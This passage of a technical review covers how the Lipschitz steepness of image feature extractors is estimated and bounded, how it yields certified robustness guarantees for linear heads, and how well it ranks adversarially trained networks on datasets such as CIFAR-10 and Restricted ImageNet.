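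The estimate can be very accurate on small problems. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares CLEVER with lipDT, a method that guarantees its result. CLEVER's values were about 1% lower on average. The largest exception was a ReLU network with 3,000 neurons, for which CLEVER gave a constant of about 127 at one point in training and below 4 at every other point. A check with lipDT confirmed that the high value was wrong. An extreme-value estimate can therefore be too high or too low, whereas a gradient search can only be too low.

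In 2018 Ian Goodfellow objected that masked gradients mislead CLEVER, which estimates a Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients. If the classifier computes a staircase function, every sampled gradient is zero, so the estimated constant is also zero and the classifier seems robust up to the largest radius that CLEVER allows. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes his broader objection as one about soundness, because CLEVER only provides a statistical approximation of a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the classification. Since this estimate can be too high, a guarantee of robustness requires a proven bound.

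CLEVER would also need changes before it could measure steepness. For one score gap, summing the absolute derivatives is easy. For a vector of features, CLEVER would need the L∞-to-L1 norm of the Jacobian at every sampled point, and this norm is NP-hard to compute exactly. The maximum gradient in a region also corresponds to the stricter local constant in which both points can vary, so it can exceed the steepness ratio at the image.

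### Upper bounds from the weights

The simplest upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is the product of the layer norms, as in the AlexNet example. It takes little compute, but it can be too high even for a tiny network, such as one that computes |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The weights of each of its two layers have a Euclidean norm of √2, so the product is 2. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, because only one of the two ReLU units is active at a time. In deep networks such overestimates multiply, so a factor of 2 in each of 18 layers would make the bound 262,144 times too high.

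LipSDP, a method based on semidefinite programming, reduces this loss by using a property of the ReLU function. If the input of a ReLU unit changes by u, its output changes by some v between 0 and u, so v(u − v) is never negative. In the |x| network, a change of u in the input changes the inputs of the two units by u and −u. If their outputs change by v₁ and v₂, then

u² − (v₁ + v₂)² = (u − v₁ + v₂)² + 2v₁(u − v₁) + 2v₂(−u − v₂).

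All three terms on the right are at least zero, so the output change v₁ + v₂ cannot be larger than u in absolute value, which proves that the Lipschitz constant is 1. LipSDP searches for the smallest constant provable by an identity of this form. The search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix of unknowns must never give a negative value when used as a quadratic form.

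The computation LipSDP requires grows quickly because its matrix needs a row and a column for each hidden unit. A convolutional layer that produces 64 channels of 32 × 32 values has 65,536 units, so its part of the matrix would have over four billion entries. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) describes such semidefinite programs as restricted to small models. It proposes a bound that is less accurate than LipSDP's but much more accurate than the product of layer norms, and that takes a similar amount of computation to the product in practice. Xu and Sivaranjani still use semidefinite programming, but they build the bound from smaller parts of a feedforward network and tighten it using information about the input region.

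Many of these bounds use Euclidean norms for the input and output, so they must be converted before they can be compared with steepness. With d input numbers and m features, steepness is at most √(d · m) times the Euclidean Lipschitz constant. For a CIFAR-10 image and 512 features, the factor is √(3,072 × 512) ≈ 1,254, so a Euclidean constant of 1 guarantees only that steepness is at most 1,254. In the two-pixel example, the converted bound is 2 × 3.26 ≈ 6.5, close to the true value of 6. On large networks, the conversion can make an already loose bound much looser.

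### Bounds near a particular image

Bound propagation avoids part of the problem by considering only inputs within the radius. It starts with the range of each pixel and works out the range of every hidden unit, layer by layer. A ReLU unit whose input stays negative has a slope of 0, and one whose input stays positive has a slope of 1. If the unit's input range includes zero, the slope may be 0 or 1. The method then combines the possible slopes into a bound on the Jacobian.

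For the one-pixel feature 10 · max(0, x − 0.5) and a radius of 0.03, the bound is exactly 0 around brightness 0.2, where the unit is always off, and exactly 10 around 0.8, where it is always on. Around 0.48, the unit's input ranges from −0.05 to 0.01, so the unit can be off or on. The bound there is again 10, about three times the steepness ratio of 3.3.

Ranges also omit how units depend on each other. If two units both equal x, and x can vary by 0.03 in either direction, their difference is always zero, but a calculation that uses only their separate ranges allows a difference of up to 0.06. A larger radius leaves more units undecided, and errors from one layer widen the ranges in the next.

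Shi and colleagues, in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, replace simple ranges with tighter relaxations that keep some of these dependencies. They can also use branch and bound, which computes separate bounds for an undecided unit being on and off, then takes the larger. On tiny models, their bounds were comparable to those of exact methods, which could not handle even slightly larger models. On larger models, their method gave tighter bounds than earlier relaxed methods and ran on networks those methods could not handle.

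An exact comparison is thus possible only on networks much smaller than the ones people usually download. For a larger extractor, one can run a strong search and compute an upper bound, using the same norms, radius and images for both. If the search finds a steepness of 300 and the bound is 360, the steepness is known fairly well. If the bound is 30,000, the search may have missed a larger value or the bound may be loose, and one cannot tell which from the two numbers alone.

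### Transformers

Many recent image networks are transformers, for which upper bounds on steepness need extra care. A transformer divides an image into patches and represents each as a vector called a token. Its self-attention layers replace each token with a weighted average computed from all tokens, and the weights depend on products of the tokens.

In the simplest version of self-attention, each token is a single number. The new value of the first token is Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ, where the weights pⱼ add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(x₁xⱼ). If the three tokens are 0, s and −s, each weight is 1/3, and the new value changes with the first token at a rate of (1 + 2s²)/3. This rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. No constant bounds the rate for every s, so standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, and one cannot simply include it in a product of layer norms.

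An image transformer with smooth layers still has finite steepness, because pixel values have a fixed range, which limits the size of the tokens computed from them. Calculating an upper bound requires a limit on token size, and the bound is sensitive to that limit. In the example, raising the limit on s from 5 to 10 raises the rate from 17 to 67. A gradient search needs no such limit and works on transformers as it does on other networks, but it gives only a lower bound.

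### What a steepness figure should state

A steepness value is hard to interpret without the norms, the radius, the dataset and the number of images. Readers also need to know whether the value is a search result, a statistical estimate or an upper bound. For a search, they need the quantity maximised, the number and size of the steps, the kind of random start and the number of restarts.

Steepness depends on the pixel scale as much as on the norm. A network with a steepness of 367.4 for pixels between 0 and 1 has a steepness of 1.44 for pixels between 0 and 255, because the same change to the image is 255 times as large on the second scale. Many networks also expect inputs divided by the standard deviation of each colour channel. If that deviation is 0.25, steepness per normalised unit is a quarter of the value per original unit, and a radius of 8/255 becomes about 0.125 in normalised units.

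Nern and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels for their ImageNet network, which turns each original pixel into a block of 64. They lowered the radius from 8/255 to 1/255 because an attacker who perturbs the enlarged image can change each pixel in a block separately, which is impossible when perturbing the original. Yang and colleagues reduced their ImageNet images to 64 × 64 pixels, so their figures do not apply to networks that take full-size photographs as input.

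The choice of layer can change the estimated steepness by a large factor. On ImageNet-size pictures, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 produces 512 maps of 7 × 7 values, and the network then averages each map into one feature. The L1 change after averaging is at most 1/49 of the change before it, so two correct estimates of the steepness of "the features" could differ by a factor of 49 or more if one is taken before averaging and the other after.

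A simple way to check the search is to double the number of steps and restarts and measure steepness again. If the estimate rises noticeably, the first search was too weak. If it stays the same, the search may have converged, but masked gradients can produce the same result, so a few large random perturbations are also worth trying.

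## Why low steepness implies robustness

The argument from low steepness to robustness has three premises:

1. A small change to an image moves the features only a little. If the steepness ratio at an image is S, a perturbation of L∞ size ε moves the features by at most S · ε in the L1 norm.
2. The head turns a small feature change into a small change in the class scores. The weight matrix W limits how much the head can magnify it.
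3. A small enough change in the scores leaves the prediction as it was. An attacker has to close the margin, which is the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of the runner-up.

The first premise restates the definition of steepness, and the third is arithmetic. The second is true of every linear head, but the protection it gives depends on the weights. A head with large weights and narrow margins can be fragile even when its input features hardly change.

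Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved an early guarantee of this kind for whole classifiers in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. Nern and colleagues later adapted the reasoning to a linear head on top of a feature extractor, proving one result about the average loss and another about single predictions. Both results use the Euclidean feature change that the AS score averages. The AS score is at most ε times the steepness, so low steepness keeps the score low.

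### How much an attack can raise the loss

Suppose an attack changes the features by a vector Δ. The score of class i then changes by Wᵢ · Δ, where Wᵢ is the row of W for that class. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most ‖Wᵢ‖₂ · ‖Δ‖₂. No score can therefore move by more than L(W) · ‖Δ‖₂, where L(W) is the length of the longest row.

The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the correct class's score is −(1 − p_y), and its derivative with respect to the score of each other class j is pⱼ. The absolute values of these derivatives add up to 2(1 − p_y), which is never more than 2. If no score changes by more than t, the loss therefore rises by at most 2t.

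Averaging over the images gives what Nern and colleagues call Lemma 1:

average loss under attack − average clean loss ≤ C · L(W) · AS(f, X),

where C is 2 for cross-entropy. The lemma also covers other losses, as long as a limited change in the scores causes a limited change in the loss. For the Euclidean distance between output and target, which is a common loss when a network predicts numbers instead of classes, C is 1 and L(W) is the spectral norm of W.

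The bound in Lemma 1 can be loose even in a tiny example. Take the linear extractor A from earlier, with features 3x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂, and an image whose two pixels are both 0.5. Its features are (2, 1). With an identity head, which passes the features on unchanged, these are also the class scores. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.313. The worst perturbation of L∞ size 0.1 raises it to 0.437, an increase of 0.124. The bound on this increase is 2 × 1 × 0.447 = 0.894, about seven times the actual value.

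Theorem 1 extends the lemma from the measured images to the whole population they come from. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the expected loss gap is at most the right-hand side of Lemma 1 plus

C₂ · √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of images and C₂ is an upper limit on the loss. If the loss never exceeds 10 and the tester wants 95% confidence, the extra term is 1.36 for 100 images and 0.14 for 10,000. The proof assumes independent images and a network that does not depend on them, so the tester should use images that played no part in training the head.

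*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) similarly bounds the adversarial loss on the new task by the clean loss plus a term that depends on the extractor's adversarial contrastive loss. A contrastive loss is low when an extractor gives similar features to two versions of the same image and different features to different images. In the adversarial form, an attacker perturbs the images to raise this loss.

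### When a single prediction is safe

A rise in the loss need not change any prediction, so Nern and colleagues also proved a condition for the predicted class itself. Theorem 2 guarantees that the classifier keeps predicting class y for a perturbed image x + δ if

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ min over j ≠ y of (score of y − score of j) / ‖W_y − Wⱼ‖₂.

The proof compares class y with one other class j at a time. Changing the features by Δ changes the gap between their scores by (W_y − Wⱼ) · Δ. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the gap shrinks by at most ‖W_y − Wⱼ‖₂ · ‖Δ‖₂, so y still scores higher than j as long as this product is smaller than the original gap. Any bias terms in the head affect the original gap but not the change in it.

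The right-hand side of the condition is the distance in feature space from f(x) to the nearest point where another class would tie with y. The theorem requires that an attacker cannot move the features that far. The class that ties at this point may not be the one with the second-highest score, since a class with a lower score may have weights that differ more from those of y.

For the image with features (2, 1), the margin is 1. The rows of the identity head differ by (1, −1), which has length √2, so the features can move by up to 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 without changing the prediction. At L∞ radius ε, the largest change in A's features has length √20 · ε ≈ 4.47ε. Theorem 2 therefore guarantees that the prediction stays the same up to a radius of 0.707 / 4.47 ≈ 0.158.

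The prediction actually holds up to a radius of 0.25. The gap between the two scores is (3x₁ + x₂) − 2x₂ = 3x₁ − x₂, and an attacker can reduce it by at most 4ε. At that radius, lowering the first pixel to 0.25 and raising the second to 0.75 makes both scores 1.5.

Theorem 2 gives a smaller radius because it does not account for the direction of the feature change. The features of A move furthest, by (−4ε, −2ε), when both pixels fall by ε. Both scores then fall, so the gap between them shrinks by only 2ε. The most effective attack on the prediction changes the features by (−2ε, 2ε), which is a shorter move but points straight at the boundary. The theorem combines the length of the first change with the direction of the second, although no perturbation of A has both.

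Other calculations lose different amounts of this information. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes two. The first assumes that the predicted class's score falls as far as it can while every other score rises as far as it can. The scores of A can change by up to 4ε and 2ε, so this guarantees the prediction only while 6ε is below the margin. The second bounds the change in the difference between the scores directly. A calculation from steepness multiplies the L1 feature change, which is at most 6ε for A, by the largest absolute entry of W_y − Wⱼ, which is 1 here.

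| What the calculation limits | Guaranteed L∞ radius for A |
|---|---|
| Euclidean feature change (Theorem 2) | 0.158 |
| L1 feature change (steepness) | 0.167 |
| Each class score separately | 0.167 |
| Difference between the class scores | 0.25 |

The last row is the approach of Hein and Andriushchenko, who divide the gap between two scores by a local Lipschitz constant of their difference. They proved that the result is exact for linear classifiers. But the approach requires the finished head, which a developer still choosing between extractors does not have.

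Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, proved a guarantee for Euclidean perturbations that treats the extractor and the head separately. The guaranteed radius is the margin divided by twice the spectral norm of W and by a local Lipschitz constant of the extractor. For A, this is 1 / (2 × 3.26) ≈ 0.154, while the true radius is 0.316. Using the difference between two rows of W, as Nern and colleagues do, would raise the guaranteed radius to 0.217.

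These guarantees only need a Lipschitz constant that holds near the image. Hein and Andriushchenko argue against using a global constant because an ideal robust classifier barely changes over large regions and changes sharply between them. A global constant reflects those sharp changes even for images far from them. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than a global bound.

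A local constant guarantees robustness only within the region it covers. For example, if a head subtracts 1 from the one-pixel feature 10 · max(0, x − 0.5) and decides by the sign of the result, the decision changes at brightness 0.6. Around brightness 0.2, the steepness ratio at radius 0.03 is 0. Dividing the margin by this ratio would suggest that no perturbation could change the decision, but the measurement guarantees the prediction only for perturbations up to 0.03. The ratio is still 0 at radius 0.3, which extends the guarantee to 0.3, while the true limit is 0.4.

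Muthukumar and Sulam improve their guarantee by leaving out ReLU units that are certain to stay off near the image, which lowers the Lipschitz constant. Leaving out more units also shrinks the region in which all of them are certain to stay off, so they look for the best compromise for each image. In typical settings, their constant was two to three times smaller than the global Lipschitz constant.

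### Tests on transferred networks

Nern and colleagues tested both results on two adversarially trained networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-100. They froze the features and trained linear heads for three new tasks. In the table below, the normalised loss gap is the rise in average loss under attack, divided by C · L(W). Lemma 1 implies this gap cannot exceed the AS score. The last column gives the share of images that met the condition of Theorem 2.

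| Source → target dataset | Normalised loss gap | AS score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Met the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | 0.09 | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 → Intel Image | 0.08 | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 2.33 | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
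| ImageNet → Intel Image | 0.05 | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The AS score was 12 to 55 times the normalised loss gap in all six cases. For the CIFAR-100 features on CIFAR-10, the upper bound from Lemma 1 on the rise in loss is about 8.6, but the attack raised the loss by only 0.74. The lemma is thus little help in predicting the size of the loss under attack, although large AS scores did go with large gaps.

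Theorem 2 was also conservative. Every image that met its condition withstood the attack, but so did many that did not meet it. With CIFAR-100 features on CIFAR-10, only 13.4% of images met the condition, while robust accuracy was 42.2%. An appendix to the paper gives somewhat different shares for the same setting, 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and 4.6% on Fashion-MNIST.

Every image that met the condition also appeared robust, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Nern and colleagues estimated both the feature change and the robust accuracy with PGD searches, so an image may seem to meet the condition when it does not, or seem robust when a stronger attack would succeed.

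They also attacked the CIFAR-100 network at larger radii. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 18.4% at twice the original radius and 6.6% at three times. Since 18.4% is more than the 11.3% of images that met the condition at the original radius, they suggest that most of those images withstand the doubled attack too. This is plausible because the condition is stricter than necessary, but the totals do not show that the same images survived.

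Lemma 1 also gives a reason to keep the head's weights small. Nern and colleagues retrained the heads with L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights in the training loss. For CIFAR-100 features on CIFAR-10, the longest row of W shrank from 4.4 to 2.1, and the gap between adversarial and clean loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. The gap also fell in four of the other five cases and stayed at 0.14 for ImageNet features on Intel Image.

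A smaller loss gap does not necessarily mean that fewer attacks succeed. As in the rescaling experiment by Walter and colleagues, halving every weight and constant in a head changes no prediction but makes the classifier less confident, which usually shrinks the loss gap. This also halves both the margin and ‖W_y − Wⱼ‖₂ in Theorem 2, so the theorem's condition stays the same. Regularisation can also change the direction of the weights, which could make the classifier more robust, but the loss gap does not distinguish this effect from rescaling.

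In another test, Nern and colleagues trained networks to predict the orientation of simple shapes, then trained linear heads on the networks' features to predict scale, orientation and position. The attack had an L∞ radius of 16/255. The adversarially trained network had an AS score of 2.29 and normalised loss gaps of 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 23.80 and 1.20 to 3.32 for the ordinarily trained network. Lemma 1 again held for every head.

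### Whether smooth and accurate classifiers exist

Yang and colleagues argue that accurate classifiers do not have to be steep, at least for common image datasets. If they did, the three premises would be of little practical use. The argument starts with a lemma about whole classifiers that predict the class with the lowest score. Suppose that near an image x of class y, no score changes by more than 1/r per unit of input change, and at x every other class scores at least 2 points more than y. Then the classifier predicts y for every image within distance r of x.

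Within distance r, each score moves by at most 1, so the gap between y's score and any rival's changes by at most 2. A gap of 2 points can therefore shrink to zero but not reverse.

Yang and colleagues then construct a classifier that satisfies the lemma. They assume that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a property they call r-separation. The score of each class is the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by r. Moving the input changes its distance to any set of images by at most the distance moved, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. An image of class y scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for the others. Any r-separated dataset therefore has a classifier that is perfectly accurate, even under attack within radius r.

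For example, suppose images have one pixel, "night" images have brightness at most 0.2, and "day" images have brightness at least 0.6. The classes are 0.4 apart, so r is 0.2. An image with brightness 0.2 scores 0 for night and 2 for day. At brightness 0.3 the scores are 0.5 and 1.5, and at brightness 0.4 both are 1.

Yang and colleagues tested whether real datasets are r-separated by measuring the smallest L∞ distance between images with different labels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is the ImageNet subset mentioned earlier.

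| Dataset | Closest pair within training set | Closest test and training image | Usual attack radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

All the distances are more than twice the attack radius, as the theorem requires. The figures exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, including three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN. *OCCAM* (2024) also found that the classes of Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, are typically well separated.

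Yang and colleagues used these results to argue that accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict. Tsipras and colleagues had constructed a dataset on which any highly accurate classifier must be fragile, but the classes in that dataset overlap, and the proof requires an attack radius at least as large as the distance between the class averages. The measured images meet neither condition.

The theorem also has limits. The measurements cover only the images in each dataset, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rarer images from different classes may be closer together. Their classifier also needs the distance to every possible image of a class, which nobody knows. A developer can use the distance to the nearest training image instead, but this is not reliable even when the classes are separated. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from other classes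 and still be far from the rest of its own class.

Learning such a classifier may also be impractical. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, a ReLU network needs exponentially many parameters to classify separated data correctly, even without an attacker. Since networks of ordinary size classify real photographs well, real data must have helpful structure beyond separation. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes a setting where an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists, but learning the robust one takes an exponential amount of data. Its experiments on datasets such as CIFAR-10 suggest that robust performance depends mainly on the amount of training data.

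The existence theorem applies to a frozen extractor if we treat its features as the inputs. If the features of different classes are at least 2r apart, and an attacker can move them by less than r, some classifier can classify those features without error under attack. That classifier works by comparing distances, so a linear head may not match it. *OCCAM* found that the Tiny ImageNet classes were also separated in the feature spaces of three networks, but this separation doesn't help if the features are steep enough for an attacker to move them by half that distance.

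### Limits of the guarantee

Low steepness alone does not make an extractor useful. An extractor that outputs the same features for every image has zero steepness, and no perturbation can change the resulting prediction. But a classifier built on these features predicts the same class for every image, so it gets only 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images right. The guarantee applies whether or not the head's prediction is correct, and classifying images from different classes correctly requires features that differ between those classes.

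The guarantee also applies to individual images, whereas steepness and the AS score are averages. An average still limits how many images can have large feature changes. If the AS score is 0.1, at most 10% of the images can have a largest feature change of 1 or more, because otherwise the average would be higher. If Theorem 2 allows every image a feature change of at least 1, then at least 90% of the predictions are safe. This calculation needs the true AS score or an upper bound on it, not a PGD estimate.

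Finally, small feature changes and wide margins guarantee a stable prediction, but a prediction can also be stable when the feature changes are large. At a radius of 0.2, the features of A can move by 0.894, more than the 0.707 that Theorem 2 allows, yet no perturbation of that size changes the prediction. In the CIFAR-10 test with CIFAR-100 features, at least 28.8% of the images withstood the attack without meeting the condition. Features can be steep in directions that don't affect the head's output, so high steepness doesn't prove that a classifier is fragile, though it is a reason to test it.

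## When steepness ranks networks correctly and when it does not

Low steepness and wide margins guarantee stable predictions, but a developer comparing two networks wants to know how often the steeper one is easier to fool. Most of the evidence on this concerns the steepness of class scores, not features, in networks trained and tested on the same dataset.

### Six training methods on four datasets

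Yang and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, then measured their steepness and accuracy on test images. They compared ordinary training, which they call natural training, with five methods meant to improve robustness:

- Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels.
- Locally linear regularisation keeps the loss close to a straight line near each training image.
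- Adversarial training uses perturbed images in place of the clean ones.
- Robust self-training adds the loss on clean images to λ times the loss on perturbed ones. (The original method also uses unlabelled images, which Yang and colleagues left out.)
- TRADES adds to the clean loss a penalty, weighted by β, on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed images.

The table shows their results on two datasets, with robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

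| Method | CIFAR-10 steepness | Clean | Robust | Restricted ImageNet steepness | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 425.71 | 93.81% | 0.00% | 32,228.51 | 93.47% | 7.89% |
| Locally linear regularisation | 94.68 | 91.44% | 22.05% | 4,795.66 | 93.44% | 52.62% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.53 | 80.74% | 21.32% | 886.75 | 88.51% | 62.14% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.01 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 2,144.66 | 92.27% | 79.90% |
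| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 83.51% | 43.51% | 287.97 | 90.33% | 82.25% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 23.80 | 83.87% | 41.75% | 394.40 | 91.14% | 81.41% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 1 | 23.15 | 84.61% | 40.89% | 355.43 | 92.06% | 79.69% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.42 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 396.67 | 90.75% | 82.28% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 20.67 | 85.11% | 39.58% | 451.57 | 92.02% | 79.24% |
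| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 200.90 | 88.92% | 82.13% |

Adversarial training, robust self-training and TRADES produced much smoother and more robust networks than natural training. The two regularisation methods also lowered steepness, but their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near 22%.

Steepness ranks a pair of these networks correctly if the steeper one is less robust. It does so for 33 of the 45 pairs on CIFAR-10 and 36 of the 45 on Restricted ImageNet. Much of this success comes from separating networks trained with the three strongest methods from the rest. Among the seven networks trained with those methods, steepness ranks only 10 of 21 pairs correctly on CIFAR-10, which is no better than chance, and 13 of 21 on Restricted ImageNet. Some of the incorrect rankings may be due to noise, because the seven networks differ little in robust accuracy and Yang and colleagues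 ran each experiment once.

Other reversals are too large to dismiss this way. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 produced networks of almost the same steepness, but the TRADES network had twice the robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, the TRADES network was 2.4 times as steep, yet its robust accuracy was 18 percentage points higher. Different margins could explain both results, but Yang and colleagues do not report margins.

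At least one apparent ranking error came from a weak attack. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the network with locally linear regularisation looked slightly more robust than the one with gradient regularisation, although it was three times as steep. Yang and colleagues also used a multi-targeted attack, which perturbs each image towards each of the other classes in turn. Under this attack, robust accuracy fell to 14.58% for locally linear regularisation and 19.15% for gradient regularisation, so the steeper network was less robust.

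Lowering steepness further does not always make a network more robust. Raising β from 3 to 6 on Restricted ImageNet halved steepness but left robust accuracy almost unchanged and lowered clean accuracy by nearly two points. In a small MNIST network, the same change reduced steepness from 7.83 to 2.87, but robust accuracy fell from 96.66% to 93.68%. A larger MNIST network trained with gradient regularisation had almost the same robust accuracy, 93.71%, although its steepness was 20.26, about seven times as high.

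Steepness was more reliable when the architecture and training method stayed the same. Yang and colleagues retrained some networks with dropout, which switches off random units during training to improve accuracy on new data. They tested adversarial training, robust self-training and two settings of TRADES, each on SVHN and CIFAR-10. In all eight cases, steepness and robust accuracy moved in opposite directions. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to TRADES at β = 6 lowered steepness from 13.05 to 8.13 and raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%. Adding dropout to robust self-training, also on CIFAR-10, raised steepness from 23.80 to 34.45 and lowered robust accuracy from 41.75% to 40.24%.

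### More than a thousand networks

Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), tested such rankings on a much larger scale. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight settings:

- the architecture (three residual networks)
- the training method (ordinary training, adversarial training, TRADES or a related method called MART)
- the number of attack steps during training
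- the optimiser
- the batch size
- data augmentation
- extra training data
- early stopping, which ends training before the network overfits.

For each network, they computed 17 measures on the training images, including local Lipschitzness, and compared them with robustness under a ten-step PGD attack at an L∞ radius of 8/255.

Kim and colleagues compared steepness with robust accuracy using Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is the share of pairs that two quantities rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Across their networks, τ was −0.40, so, ignoring ties, the steeper network was less robust in about 70% of pairs. In the work of Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the steeper network was less robust in 33 of 45 pairs, which corresponds to a τ of −0.47.

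The relation also appears among networks trained with the same method. When Kim and colleagues computed τ separately for each training method, the average was −0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.15. When they varied one setting and kept the other seven fixed, the average τ ranged from −0.28 for data augmentation to −0.70 for the number of attack steps, but the standard deviations ranged from 0.44 to 0.72. Steepness therefore often gave the wrong ranking for a particular change in training, even though it was right on average.

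Some other measures did better, but most of them include an attack on the classifier. The margin on attacked training images, measured in predicted probabilities, had a τ of 0.60 with test robust accuracy. The same margin on clean images had a τ of only −0.14, so a wide margin on clean images is not a good sign of robustness. The product of the layers' spectral norms, which is computed without the images, had a τ of −0.15. The local steepness measure was much more closely related to robustness than this global one, which supports measuring steepness near the data.

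Most of the paper concerns a different quantity, the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. Local Lipschitzness correlated negatively with this gap (τ = −0.23), so smoother networks tended to have larger gaps. This is partly because a network with no robust accuracy has no gap. For example, the naturally trained CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues is very steep and has zero robust accuracy on both sets. Their adversarially trained network is much smoother, but its robust accuracy is about 50 points lower on test images than on training images. When Kim and colleagues considered only networks with a low loss on attacked training images, the correlation disappeared (τ = 0.04).

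Yang and colleagues suspected that current methods of training for smoothness hurt generalisation. Kim and colleagues saw no sign that local Lipschitzness itself does, and found it more useful for predicting robust accuracy than for predicting the generalisation gap. But their linear regressions predicted robust accuracy poorly, and they warn against calling one model better than another because it scores better on some measure. Their main experiments cover only residual networks on CIFAR-10 and rely on a short PGD attack.

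Croce and colleagues found a similar overall pattern in the public models on RobustBench. They plotted the steepness of the class scores against robust accuracy under AutoAttack for CIFAR-10 models with several architectures, and the two were clearly related.

### High steepness without fragility

Steepness can change by any factor without affecting any prediction. Suppose we multiply both features of the map A by 10 and divide the weights of its head by 10. The class scores stay the same for every image, so the same attacks succeed, but the steepness of the features rises from 6 to 60. Theorem 2 gives the same guarantee for both versions because the changes in the features and the features' distance to the nearest class boundary both grow tenfold.

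Class scores have a similar problem. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying all scores by a constant changes their Lipschitz constant but not the classifier's predictions, and concludes that the Lipschitz constant of the scores is not informative by itself. *Position* (2025) makes the related recommendation that measures intended to explain accuracy on new data should account for the changes that leave a network's behaviour the same.

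Differences in the scale of the scores may have helped steepness rank networks correctly in the comparisons above. Croce and colleagues found that most robust CIFAR-10 models are underconfident, meaning that they give their predictions lower probabilities than their accuracy justifies, while an ordinarily trained model was overconfident. Multiplying the robust models' scores by a constant greater than 1 would partly correct their underconfidence. Part of the gap in score steepness between ordinary and robust networks may therefore reflect the size of the scores, not how easily an attacker can change their order.

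Scale can also make steepness rank robust networks in the wrong order when it is measured in the middle layers. Croce and colleagues measured steepness layer by layer, using 256 images and a 50-step search in which both points of each pair could move within the radius. The two most robust networks were the smoothest at the output, but in the middle layers they were steeper than all the others except the ordinarily trained network. Croce and colleagues suggest that the activation function may be the cause, since these two networks use Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU. These layer-by-layer measurements are closer to the developer's situation than the measurements of class scores, because the developer also has to judge features inside a network.

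High steepness can also come from a feature that the head does not use. Suppose we add a third feature to A, equal to 100 times the first pixel, and give it a weight of zero in the head. Again, no prediction changes, but moving both pixels by t now changes the three features by 4t, 2t and 100t, so steepness rises from 6 to 106.

Features can move in many directions without changing a real head's prediction, even if none of the head's weights is zero. A linear head with ten classes predicts the class with the highest score, and nine differences between scores are enough to determine which is highest. Each difference depends on one direction in feature space, so with 512 features there are at least 503 independent directions in which the features can move without changing any of the differences. Steepness includes movement in all of these directions.

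However, the developer cannot dismiss such movement before choosing a head. If another head used the third feature to predict whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5, a tiny change could flip its prediction for an image with a brightness of 0.501. A steepness of 106 could therefore be harmless for one task and dangerous for another, depending on how close the images come to the head's decision boundary.

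Steepness can also overstate vulnerability when it is measured too far from the images. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (Lassance, Gripon and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two training points from different classes and a classifier whose output jumps halfway between them. This function has no finite Lipschitz constant, but its slope at the training points is zero, and no perturbation of a training point smaller than half the distance between them changes the prediction.

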